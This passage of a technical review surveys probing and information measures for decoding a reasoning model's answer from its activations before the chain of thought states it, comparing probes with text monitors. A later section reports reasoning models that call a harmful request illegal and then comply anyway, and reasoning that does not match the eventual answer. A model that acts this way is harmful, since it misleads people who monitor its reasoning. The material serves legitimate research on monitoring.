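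The linear reader gains nothing from a and b alone when scored in bits, but it does gain something when scored by accuracy. The rule "say 1 unless both flips are 0" is linear, and it is right in three cases out of four. In bits, any linear forecast that leans toward this rule loses at least as much on the fourth case as it gains on the other three. Studies can therefore disagree if some report a probe's accuracy and others its log-loss.

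### Linear readers and depth

Real networks do something similar over many layers. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on sixteen successive blocks of ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. The probe on the input misclassified 99% of new images. The error was 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and it rose only once in between, from 76% to 77%. The error fell overall even though, as they point out, no layer can contain more information about the label than the layer before it.

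Part of this improvement comes from the method. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of a layer into a single number. That left the probe 3 numbers at the input, too few to classify a photograph well, and 2,048 at the end. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six consecutive blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so the layers were making the label easier to read even where the vectors stayed the same size.

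Alain and Bengio found the regularity surprising, because training pushes only the last layer to be linearly readable. A language model's last layer has to predict the next token, and the eventual answer may be thousands of tokens away. That may be why probes for the eventual answer tend to do best somewhat before the last layer.

### Readers who are short of data

V-information assumes that the reader finds the best function in the family, but a real probe has to learn its function from examples and may have only a few. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) proposed a measure that accounts for the limited number of examples.

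Their reader is a Bayesian agent that starts with a prior over possible rules and updates it on the examples seen so far. Bayesian mutual information is the agent's average surprise at the target without the input, minus its average surprise with the input. The surprise is calculated from the agent's beliefs but averaged using the true frequencies, so the result can be negative if the input misleads the agent.

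Theorem 2 of the paper is that the data-processing inequality fails for this measure. The proof is a counterexample:

1. Draw a count C from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with true mean m.
2. Let the target be 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(C−m)), so that counts above the mean make a 1 likely and counts below it make a 0 likely.
3. Give the agent the correct rule but not the value of m.
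4. Compare what the agent gains from C with what it gains from the centred count, C − m.

Suppose m is 100 and the agent sees a count C of 103. The true chance of a 1 is about 95%, but an agent that doesn't know m can't tell whether 103 is high or low. If it sees the centred count, C − m = 3, it gets the right probability. Subtracting a constant is reversible, so C and C − m have the same Shannon information about the target, but the agent predicts the target better from C − m unless it was already certain of m.

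With more examples the agent learns m, and the advantage goes away. Pimentel and Cotterell prove in general that if the truth is among the rules the agent considers, then under standard conditions its Bayesian information converges to the Shannon value as the data grows. Otherwise, it converges to V-information. So activations can help a reader in two ways. They can reduce the number of examples it needs, which stops mattering once it has enough, or they can supply a computation outside its family, as in the exclusive-or case, where no number of examples helps.

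Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on amounts of data ranging from one example to an entire annotated corpus, in four languages. With very little data, probes using vectors from BERT and its relatives were worse at labelling grammatical relations than a baseline that used only the label frequencies. The vectors have so many dimensions that the probe fits chance patterns in the few examples it has. A researcher with a few dozen labelled chains of thought could run into the same problem and might wrongly conclude that the activations lack the answer.

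### Measuring what activations add

Comparing a probe's score with a text reader's score doesn't show how much the activations would add for someone who already has the text. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure this directly. They train one probe on a baseline B alone, padded with zeros, and another on B together with the activations. The difference in their costs estimates

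I_V(H → Y | B) = Ent_V(Y | B) − Ent_V(Y | B, H)

In the exclusive-or example, let a and b be the baseline and ab the activation. A linear reader gains nothing from a and b. It gains 0.31 bits from ab alone, since a product of 1 guarantees that the flips match and a product of 0 makes them more likely to differ. Subtracting the baseline's score from the activation's would therefore value the hidden unit at 0.31 bits. But a linear reader that already has a and b gains a full bit from ab, which is what conditional probing would report. The corresponding Shannon quantity, I(Y; ab | a, b), is zero, as is the term I(Y; H | S) in the proof that the text sets the limit.

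Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on ELMo, an older language model with two layers that take context into account. They measured how much information each layer added about a word's part of speech, beyond a baseline vector for the word by itself. Subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent deficit came from losing information about the word itself, which the baseline already supplies.

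The 0.20 bits are not evidence that ELMo's activations hold more usable information than the text, because the baseline used only one word of the sentence. Applying conditional probing to a chain of thought would require a baseline that extracts information well from the whole prefix. Otherwise, the measured gain would include anything in the text that the baseline missed. Hewitt and colleagues take no position on which family of probes is right, and treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the model stores a property.

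They also respond to the 2020 argument against probing BERT for grammar. They point out that a table assigning each sentence a unique whole number would have as much mutual information with grammar as BERT's vectors do, but would be useless to nearly everyone. They conclude that mutual information was never the right quantity for probing to estimate.

### Where the usable information comes from

Lydia Nottingham, in a blog post about the data-processing inequality, accepts these results but thinks they leave out the most important point, which is that the processing function itself contains information. Someone had to learn that function, usually from far more data than it is later applied to. In the Poisson example, the agent doesn't know m, and the function that subtracts m supplies it. In the encryption example, someone trying out decryptions must know something about the language to recognise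 which output is the plain text. Learned representations such as BERT's come from a great deal of text. Nottingham questions whether one can use the function, ignore all the data behind it, and claim to have broken the inequality.

The objection holds for the Poisson example. The centred count, C − m, is a function of both C and m, so the data-processing inequality implies only that it can't be more informative than C and m together. It has an advantage over C alone only when the agent doesn't know m.

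It doesn't work for RSA. The public key mathematically determines the private one, so a sufficiently powerful reader can compute the private key and decrypt the message without knowing any English. In the basic scheme, the reader can also check a guess at the plain text by encrypting it and comparing the result with the message. The reader does need a method for this, but the method is a short program. (For ciphers without a public key, Nottingham has a point, because wrong keys also produce outputs and one may need to know the language to reject them.)

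The exclusive-or example also counts against the view that every processing function must be learned, because the product ab has no trained parameters. Someone still had to choose it, but specifying one of the 16 functions from two bits to one takes at most 4 bits. That choice is made once, and the product then gives a gain of one bit on every new pair of flips.

In an experiment, Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognizing handwritten digits before training, when its weights were still random and contained nothing learned from data. The probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% after some of these random layers, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. The network's designers knew that its kind of layer suits images, so it did draw on outside knowledge, but that design choice is far from the learned function Nottingham has in mind.

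For language models, though, the objection mostly holds. DeepSeek-R1's weights contain history that it learned in training. A reader who knew no history couldn't work out option B from the question, even with unlimited computing power. The same reader could solve a self-contained logic puzzle with enough work. So a probe might beat a text reader because of knowledge in the weights or because of computation on the prefix, and its score alone doesn't show which.

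Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, offer a way to keep accounts of both. Take all programs P that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and pick the one that minimises

length of P in bits + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that a reader with this time limit can learn from it. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that reader. Unlike V-information, which has no penalty for complicated functions within the family, this definition counts every bit of the function. It also allows for a reader who already has some string, such as a trained model, and leaves the bits of that string out of the count.

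Their work supports Nottingham in one way, since they treat the information in the function as real and try to measure it. But they also argue that computation can create such information without outside data. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games using only the rules and games against itself. The trained network is large even though the rules fit on a page.

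Computation can also make information harder to use. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Finzi and colleagues prove that, to any reader limited to polynomial time (a standard definition of feasible computation), the output has nearly as much entropy as a truly random string of the same length, even though its Shannon entropy is only that of the seed. So processing the text doesn't guarantee that a layer's activations are easier to read than the text itself. Researchers have to test this for each layer and each target.

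### Estimators as limited readers

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing a reader by directly estimating the mutual information inside a network. In the best-known attempt, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that a network's layers first gain information about the input during training and then lose some of it. They suggested that this loss, which they called compression, is why networks work well on new data.

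Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. The input was one of 4,096 equally likely patterns. The neurons used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1, and the researchers sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins before computing the information. They also saw the compression, but it disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU.

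A model with a single hidden neuron shows why. When the neuron's weight is small, its outputs cluster around zero and fall into few bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over more bins, so the measured information rises. When the weight is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. Outputs of 0.9999 and 0.99999 still differ, but both fall in the top bin. With ReLU, positive outputs have no upper limit, so the measured information keeps growing with the weight.

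The true mutual information does not rise and fall this way. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that in a deterministic network with an activation function like tanh, almost every setting of the weights gives different inputs different activations. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, every layer therefore carries log₂(4,096) = 12 bits about the input before, during and after training. If the input is continuous, the true value is infinite. As Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimates flattened out and approached the constant value.

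The last layers in this experiment had as few as two neurons. Two neurons with 30 bins each have 900 possible combinations, so an estimate for such a layer can be at most 9.8 bits, which is below 12 bits whatever the network does. Binned information can also rise from one layer to the next, which true information can't. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 0.01 and 0.02, they share a bin and the measured information is zero. If the next layer multiplies these outputs by 50, they become 0.5 and 1, and the measured information rises to 1 bit.

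Binned mutual information is a case of V-information. If V is the set of all functions that receive only the binned activations, then I_V from the activations to the input is exactly the binned mutual information. These values can still be informative about a network. Goldfeld and colleagues found that they track how tightly the network clusters inputs of the same class, which changes during training. But Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen confirmed that different ways of binning can either support or contradict the compression hypothesis, and *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimating the information between input and layer in a deterministic network "problematic, if not futile".

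Goldfeld and colleagues also trained networks that add a little random noise to every neuron as they run. In these networks, the true mutual information is finite and can change. With a small amount of noise, they classified handwritten digits about as well as the ordinary network. Most language models have no such noise in their layers, so a finite estimate that varies from layer to layer usually depends on the estimator as well as the model.

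### Planning measured through learned codes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used mutual information to study how far ahead a model plans. They avoided probes because a powerful probe may compute an answer that the model itself hasn't computed. Instead, they trained an encoder to compress a prompt's activations from every layer except the last into one of 256 codes. A second encoder compressed the last-layer vector at each later token into one of 64 codes. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and used those counts to compute the mutual information between the two codes.

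Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on artificial tasks. In one, the model continued strings from an invented grammar, and the measured information between the prompt and the model's later states fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In another, the prompt listed the edges of a small graph in random order, and the model had to write a path from a start node to a goal. When two nodes lay between start and goal, the prompt's code was more informative about the second than about the first. The researchers compare this to solving a maze backwards from the exit. They conclude that the models plan further ahead when the task requires it.

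The codes are very coarse. For the short path task, the encoder replaced about 590,000 numbers with one of 256 codes, which is at most 8 bits. When a decoder reconstructed the activations from the code, the typical error was three quarters the size of the activations. The encoder is trained to keep whatever helps most with reconstruction, so it may discard a small but decisive signal about a later token.

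For the grammar result, the prompt determines every later state at temperature zero, so its true mutual information with each state is that state's entropy, and there is no reason to expect it to shrink with distance. Random sampling would make some of the decline real, but the rest comes from information the encoder discarded. The fall to a fifth therefore shows that information about later tokens becomes less prominent in the prompt's activations, but it can't show that the information is absent.

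Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn that the absolute values depend on the number of codes, and they only interpret comparisons within one setting. They also tested the method on artificial data with known mutual information, and the codes ranked the cases correctly. But those tests varied how strongly two labels were linked, with each label tied to whole sets of activations. None of the tests involved a faint signal hidden among much larger ones, and a plan for a distant token might be such a signal.

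Their other criticism of probing is that V-information can depend on the target's scale. If the target is a continuous number and the reader is a linear model with a fixed error size, multiplying the target by 10 multiplies the V-information by 100, even though the relationship between the input and the target hasn't changed. This is a defect when the target is a future activation vector, but it doesn't affect a multiple-choice answer, because the letters A to D have no scale.

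The graph task gives the most informative comparison. Each graph had two correct paths and at least one decoy that led nowhere. In models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, when the model wrote one correct path, the prompt's code had 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about a decoy. For longer paths the ratio was about 1.5. Shannon information about the full activations gives no reason to expect this gap, because an ideal reader could work out the unused path and the decoy equally well from the list of edges. The gap appears because the encoder has room for very little information, and the unused correct path is among the things it keeps.

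## Reading the answer before the text states it

How much usable information a text holds depends on its reader, so what a study of early decoding can show depends on which readers it compares. Boppana and colleagues used an attention probe, a forced answer and a text monitor to predict a model's eventual answer at each step of its reasoning. On easy questions, the probe and the forced answer predicted that answer correctly long before the monitor did.

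### Three predictions from one prefix

The models were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions that usually take several steps to solve.

Boppana and colleagues trained one probe per layer on MMLU-Redux responses. They cut each response at random points so the probes would learn to work from prefixes of any length, and applied the same probes to GPQA-Diamond. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over all points in DeepSeek-R1's responses, fell from 88% on held-out MMLU-Redux questions to 68% on GPQA-Diamond.

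An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28% on MMLU-Redux, which is chance, and the linear probe on one position at a time did little better. The activation vector at an arbitrary position therefore held almost no information about the answer that a linear probe could use.

To measure how far the reasoning lagged behind the probe, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the response. They calculated the difference between the two curves' slopes in each 5% stretch of the response, then averaged those differences. A result near zero means that further reasoning helped both methods about equally.

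| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They call the reasoning on MMLU-Redux "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were undecided after its answer can already be decoded. They consider DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond genuine.

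The measure compares how fast the accuracies rise, not how high they are, so a constant 30-point lead for the probe over the monitor would give a result of zero. On MMLU-Redux the probe started high and had little room to improve, while the monitor caught up as the text began to point to an answer, so the 0.417 largely reflects how early the probe was right. On GPQA-Diamond all three methods started near chance and rose together. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose GPQA-Diamond figure is about half its MMLU-Redux figure.

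Model size, like difficulty, affected how early the answer could be decoded. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Average probe accuracy was 55% for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and 73% for the largest (32 billion). The full R1's answers were decodable earliest, probably because it has more of the relevant facts in its weights and needs less reasoning to reach an answer.

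Decoding the answer early can save computation. Boppana and colleagues simulated stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence passed a threshold and taking the probe's answer. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux with a 95% threshold and 50% on GPQA-Diamond with an 80% threshold, keeping 97% of the original accuracy in both cases. (The paper's abstract gives different token savings, up to 80% and 30% respectively.) The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation, which is an advantage over any separate text reader, whatever information the text contains.

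*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* tested a more cautious rule on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The rule determined within the first five tokens of reasoning whether the model would skip the rest of it. At the stricter of two thresholds, the model skipped the rest on 12.4% of MMLU questions. Average accuracy over twelve tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points.

### The monitor's instructions

The monitor could reply "N/A", wasn't allowed to solve the question, and was told to treat discussion of an option as neutral. These rules suited Boppana and colleagues' aim of finding out whether the text had indicated an answer, but they make the monitor a poor test of what a reader could infer.

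Suppose DeepSeek-R1 and another reader each get 90% of the questions right. Both must then be right on at least 80% of them, so the reader could predict R1's answer at least 80% of the time by giving its own answer, without looking at the reasoning. A monitor that follows its instructions can't use its own answers this way.

Forced answering has no such restriction. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux responses, both forced answering and the probe did better than the monitor early on. When the forced answer and the probe disagreed near the start of a response, the forced answer was right more often. A reader with the model's own abilities could therefore have recovered the answer from the text so far, so the probe's advantage over the monitor is not evidence that the activations held information that the prefix and the weights lacked.

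Forced answering recreates the activations from the text, so someone who had kept only the transcript and a copy of the weights could do it later. It doesn't show that a reader without the weights could have predicted the answer as well.

A forced answer can also be wrong when the prefix contains the information needed to get it right, because the inserted ending is text that the model would not have written at that point. In the smaller models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. A longer prefix contains the shorter one, so it can't hold less information about the answer, and the decline must come from forcing the answer. Rollouts avoid this problem because the model writes its own continuation.

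A correct forced answer also doesn't show that the answer was already in the activations at the cut. The model processes the inserted tokens through all its layers before it answers, so it may finish the computation then. Its answer may also change if the cut comes a hundred tokens later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a model as committed only once its directly elicited answer is correct and stays correct at every later cut. On arithmetic problems, this usually happened only near the end of the reasoning, although linear probes could read information about the carried digits well before then.

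### Reading the model's own mistakes

A probe might predict the model's eventual answer only by identifying the correct one, which a well-informed reader of the text could also do. Questions the model gets wrong can test for this, because a reader who only solved them would fail to predict the model's answers. Han and colleagues looked at 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B had answered incorrectly. Their probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time.

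The probe also worked before any option letter had appeared in the reasoning. At those positions it was 40 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, so it wasn't just picking up a letter from the text.

Han and colleagues had earlier tried and failed to decode the answer early in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe scored 29.4%, against 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. It reached 91.5% only at the end. The probe could read only the last 64 tokens, so it may have missed earlier positions where the answer was readable. The smaller model may also have depended more on its reasoning to reach an answer.

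The text gives some clues to what the probe picks up. Boppana and colleagues used the same monitor model to mark steps where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe assigned its answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. Those responses had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This is a weaker pattern than the abstract claims when it says they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. Still, a reader of the text could use it, since a chain of thought without such moments is more likely to come from a model whose answer won't change.

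Boppana and colleagues found less consistent results when they checked whether reconsiderations in the text tended to come within ten steps of a jump in the probe's prediction. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump as elsewhere, but the pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and it changed with the window size and threshold.

### Before any reasoning

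In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) examined activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used five ordinary chat models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

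Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activation vector at the colon. Cox and colleagues built the probe by averaging the vectors for training questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracting the average for "no". They scored a new question by how closely its vector aligned with that difference. A simple linear probe seems to be enough here because it always reads the same position, whereas Boppana and colleagues' linear probe had to work at any position in a long response.

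They also tested how much the answers depended on the reasoning. In one test they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer, which amounts to forced answering before the reasoning starts. In the other they replaced it with a version that GPT-5 had subtly edited to imply the opposite answer. Both tests used 50 questions per model and task that the model had originally answered correctly. The ranges below cover the five models.

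| Task | Probe AUROC | Average accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |

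The probes were weakest on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out those answers during the reasoning, so there is less to read beforehand. This explanation fits the differences between tasks only loosely, because reasoning helped almost as much on the sport questions, where the probes did better. It doesn't fit the two Gemma models' results on logical deduction. Gemma 2 9B had the best probe even though it gained 24 points from reasoning, and Gemma 2 2B had the worst even though it gained nothing. The smaller model's answers may have depended more on later random draws, since the researchers sampled at temperature 0.7.

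Before the reasoning starts, the prefix contains little more than the question and some worked examples. Many of these questions are easy for a person, such as whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate, but Gemma 2 2B agreed with the official labels on only 81% of the social questions. Predicting its answers from those labels would give an AUROC of about 0.81 if its errors were evenly balanced between yes and no. The probe got 0.996, so it must have predicted many of the model's errors as well as its correct answers.

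On logical deduction, removing the reasoning changed none of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's 50 answers, although its probe had an AUROC of only 0.707. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 50 included only questions the model had got right. Still, they suggest that the prefix determined more of the answer than this simple probe could extract.

The anachronism task shows that reasoning can still affect the answer even when a probe can decode that answer early. The probes were nearly perfect on this task, yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. A probe predicts the answer the model will give if it writes its own reasoning. If someone else supplies the next part of the text, the model continues from a different prefix, which can change its answer.

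### When a readable answer is also in use

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used what the probe detected, Cox and colleagues tried to push the model away from answers it had got right by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to one layer's activations at every token the model wrote. This technique, called steering, often flipped the answers, and did so more often than equally strong steering in random directions at right angles to the probe's.

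The random pushes are an important comparison because a push strong enough to wreck the reasoning leaves the model guessing, and guessing on a yes-or-no question flips half the answers. The flip rate for random pushes leveled off at around 50%. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier abstract of the same work, reported that steering along the probe's direction flipped answers in over 50% of cases, but that figure would mean little without the random pushes for comparison.

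The researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may only have biased the choice of that last word. They acknowledge this and leave open whether steering changed anything already determined beforehand. In some cases the reasoning changed as well. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave an answer that followed from it. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a suitable false premise requires intact reasoning. But their automated judge classified 108 of 200 randomly sampled steered responses as having both false premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow from them, which looks more like damaged reasoning.

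They found little effect in GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model they tested. Its probes were much weaker, except on anachronisms, where the AUROC was above 0.9. Even there, steering along the probe's direction flipped barely more answers than steering in a random direction. The answer could be read from the activations, but there was no evidence that the model used it in that form.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did find an effect in reasoning models, but they studied a different kind of choice, whether to call an external tool. They predicted this choice, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Steering flipped the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning then often justified the new choice.

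Rhyming verse allows a more precise test. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui gave models a first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and had them write a rhyming second line. Linear probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word, and in the largest models of all three families they clearly outperformed probes one token later. Ma and Rui then used a method called activation patching, in which they copied the line-break activation from a run whose first line ended in "fear" into one whose first line ended in "fright". If the model relies on that activation, the second line should now rhyme with "fear".

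In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at the best layer switched 63% of second lines to the new rhyme. With only five pairs of prompts, the confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. In the other models the researchers tested, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect, but patching the word "fright" itself did change the rhyme in most of them. Later tokens can attend directly to that word, so these models can produce the rhyme without using the copy of it at the line break, even though a probe can read it there.

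In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans a word only if an internal representation of that word both causes the model to write it later and shapes the text leading up to it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the ability to plan grew with model size. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

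Activations can also strongly affect the next few words with little effect on the answer. In a synthetic task, Han and colleagues replaced the activation just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate with one from just before it named another. The swap changed which candidate the model named next in 70% of cases, but the eventual answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without a swap. Han and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, but it shows how a probe could track an influential part of the activations and still provide little information about the eventual answer.

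### Why activations contain hints of later text

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two possible explanations for why a model's activations would help predict a distant answer when the model is trained to predict only the next token. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that is useless for the next token but will help later. With breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next token happen to help with later ones too.

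Training can produce pre-caching because later positions read earlier activations through attention, so an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues blocked this signal in what they call myopic training, where each position learns only from its own prediction error. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary one must have benefited from computing ahead.

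They first built a task that rewards computing ahead. At each position n, a small transformer receives a random number x(n) and a random bit. If the bit is 0, the correct output is x(n). If the bit is 1, it is

sin(10·x(n−1)) + sin(10·x(n−2)) + … + sin(10·x(n−10))

The value sin(10·x(n)) doesn't help at position n, but later positions may need it. Computing each sine once, when the number arrives, is much easier than computing ten of them at the end. When the bit was 1 in 30% of cases, an ordinary model reached a scaled error of 0.003. A myopic model reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

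Linear probes found sin(10·x(n)) in the ordinary model's first layer at position n. The correlation between x(n) and sin(10·x(n)) is practically zero, so a linear probe could recover nothing useful about the sine from x(n) alone. The network learned in training to make the sine linearly readable, as the extra hidden unit did for the exclusive-or in that example.

Wu and colleagues got a different result on ordinary text. They trained a small GPT-2 model both ways and measured the average log loss per token, which was 3.28 for the ordinary model, 3.40 for the myopic one, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't read any earlier position. So the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, and breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2's earlier activations contribute. In a second family of models, the gap in loss between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion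 parameters, which suggests that larger models compute ahead more. None of these experiments tested models like DeepSeek-R1, which learn their reasoning through reinforcement learning.

Breadcrumbs could account for much of the early decoding on recall questions. A model that is about to write a sentence on what a historical term means needs to retrieve that meaning, which also points to option B. Computing ahead lets a probe read the result earlier, but it adds no Shannon information about the answer.

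### How far ahead probes can read

Studies of rhyme and reasoning need a baseline for how well later tokens can be predicted from a model's activations on ordinary text. Ma and Rui had three models continue 1,000 passages from a large general collection, trained linear probes on the activations to predict the token a given number of places ahead, and tested the probes on 200 more passages. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies in any layer of any model. In the couplets, the rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average, and the probes predicted it far better than they predicted ordinary text at that distance. Evidently, probes can predict a specific word that far ahead only when something constrains it, and in a couplet the constraint is a word already visible in the text.

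*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* reports a similar decline within chains of thought. Its probes pass one activation vector through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the twelve tasks. For the next two tokens, the probe's top five predictions included the true token more than half the time. Beyond that, accuracy generally fell. It fell less on tasks with very regular reasoning, such as counting through a list, where a reader with only the text could also guess what comes next.

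Sometimes a probe can read the answer only shortly before the text states it. In Han and colleagues' synthetic task, the probe was at chance 16 tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote the answer in its conclusion, 39% accurate four tokens before, and 86% accurate one token before. One token before, the probe may be reading the next word rather than a conclusion.

On questions about general knowledge and common sense, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* found an early signal of the answer in Qwen3-32B, as Boppana and colleagues did in their models. But on almost every task, the best early probe was correct less often than the model was when it answered without reasoning. The researchers describe the early signal as a rough gist of the answer rather than the result of a plan. Their probe reads a single position, so it may miss information that an attention probe over the whole prefix would find.

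Some apparent foresight comes from visible features of the question. The same researchers tried to predict the total length of the reasoning from its first few activations, and succeeded mainly on tasks where the reasoning length is proportional to the input length. Their predictions were poor on a task about finding paths in a graph, where the input length doesn't indicate how long the reasoning will be.

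In parity, one of the twelve tasks, the model must say whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list, and it counts through the list in its reasoning. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in the specially trained model, which is about chance. After the last digit, it gave 0.97. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.51 and 0.94. Direct answering without reasoning was also close to random. But the question contains the whole list, so a program of a few lines could predict the model's eventual answer from the text before the reasoning began, more accurately than either the probe or direct answering, as long as the model counts correctly.

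## Whether stronger text readers close the gap

A few lines of code can predict better than a probe on the parity task because the task has a known procedure. Most questions have no such procedure, so researchers compare the probe with a text reader, which may be a model they train, a model they prompt or a person they hire. The result depends heavily on which reader they choose.

### Predicting unsafe responses

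Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, report one of the widest margins in favour of a probe. They gave open-weight reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, and predicted at the end of the chain of thought whether the response would refuse (safe) or comply (unsafe). The reasoning was often a poor guide to the response. In one case the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then gave instructions anyway.

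The probe read the last layer's activation at the end of the reasoning, compressed it to 50 numbers and applied logistic regression. The text readers used the request and the written reasoning. They included seven computer science graduate students, the OpenAI models GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, classifiers built to detect harmful text, and ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task.

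In the comparison with people, the probe, GPT-4.1 and some of the students had 100 labelled examples to learn from. The probe did best on the 60 test responses. The students who had studied the examples did worse than those who hadn't, and in interviews they said they relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning. One said that studying all the examples properly would have taken 20 hours. If about a quarter of the test responses were safe, as in the full data, the scores depend on about fifteen safe cases, so the exact ranking of the readers is uncertain.

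The larger test used F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of predicted refusals that were real with the share of real refusals that were predicted. On StrongReject, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, the probe on a 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.1. GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, scored 52.1, the best harmfulness classifier 51.8 and ModernBERT 43.6. Chan and colleagues report a spread of 2 to 6 points for these scores over five random seeds, but no confidence interval for the differences between them.

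F1 depends on where a predictor draws the line between safe and unsafe. The researchers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which judges the whole ranking, and there the probe's advantage is less consistent. It led clearly on two of the five models they tested with StrongReject and roughly tied on two. On the fifth, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it lost by 54.2 to 61.1 to a classifier that had been built only to recognise harmful text. (ModernBERT's published scores for that model are identical to its scores for the 7-billion-parameter one, spreads included, so one set may be a copying error.)

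The probe's lead over ModernBERT may also be partly due to the small number of requests. Logistic regression on 50 numbers can learn from a few dozen examples, while a language model with hundreds of millions of weights usually needs more, so this kind of advantage shrinks as the data grows.

Chan and colleagues also applied the probe to unfinished reasoning. Its F1 score rose from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. They used only probes on the unfinished reasoning, so the result shows that early prediction is possible but not that it requires activations.

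### Predicting success in mathematics

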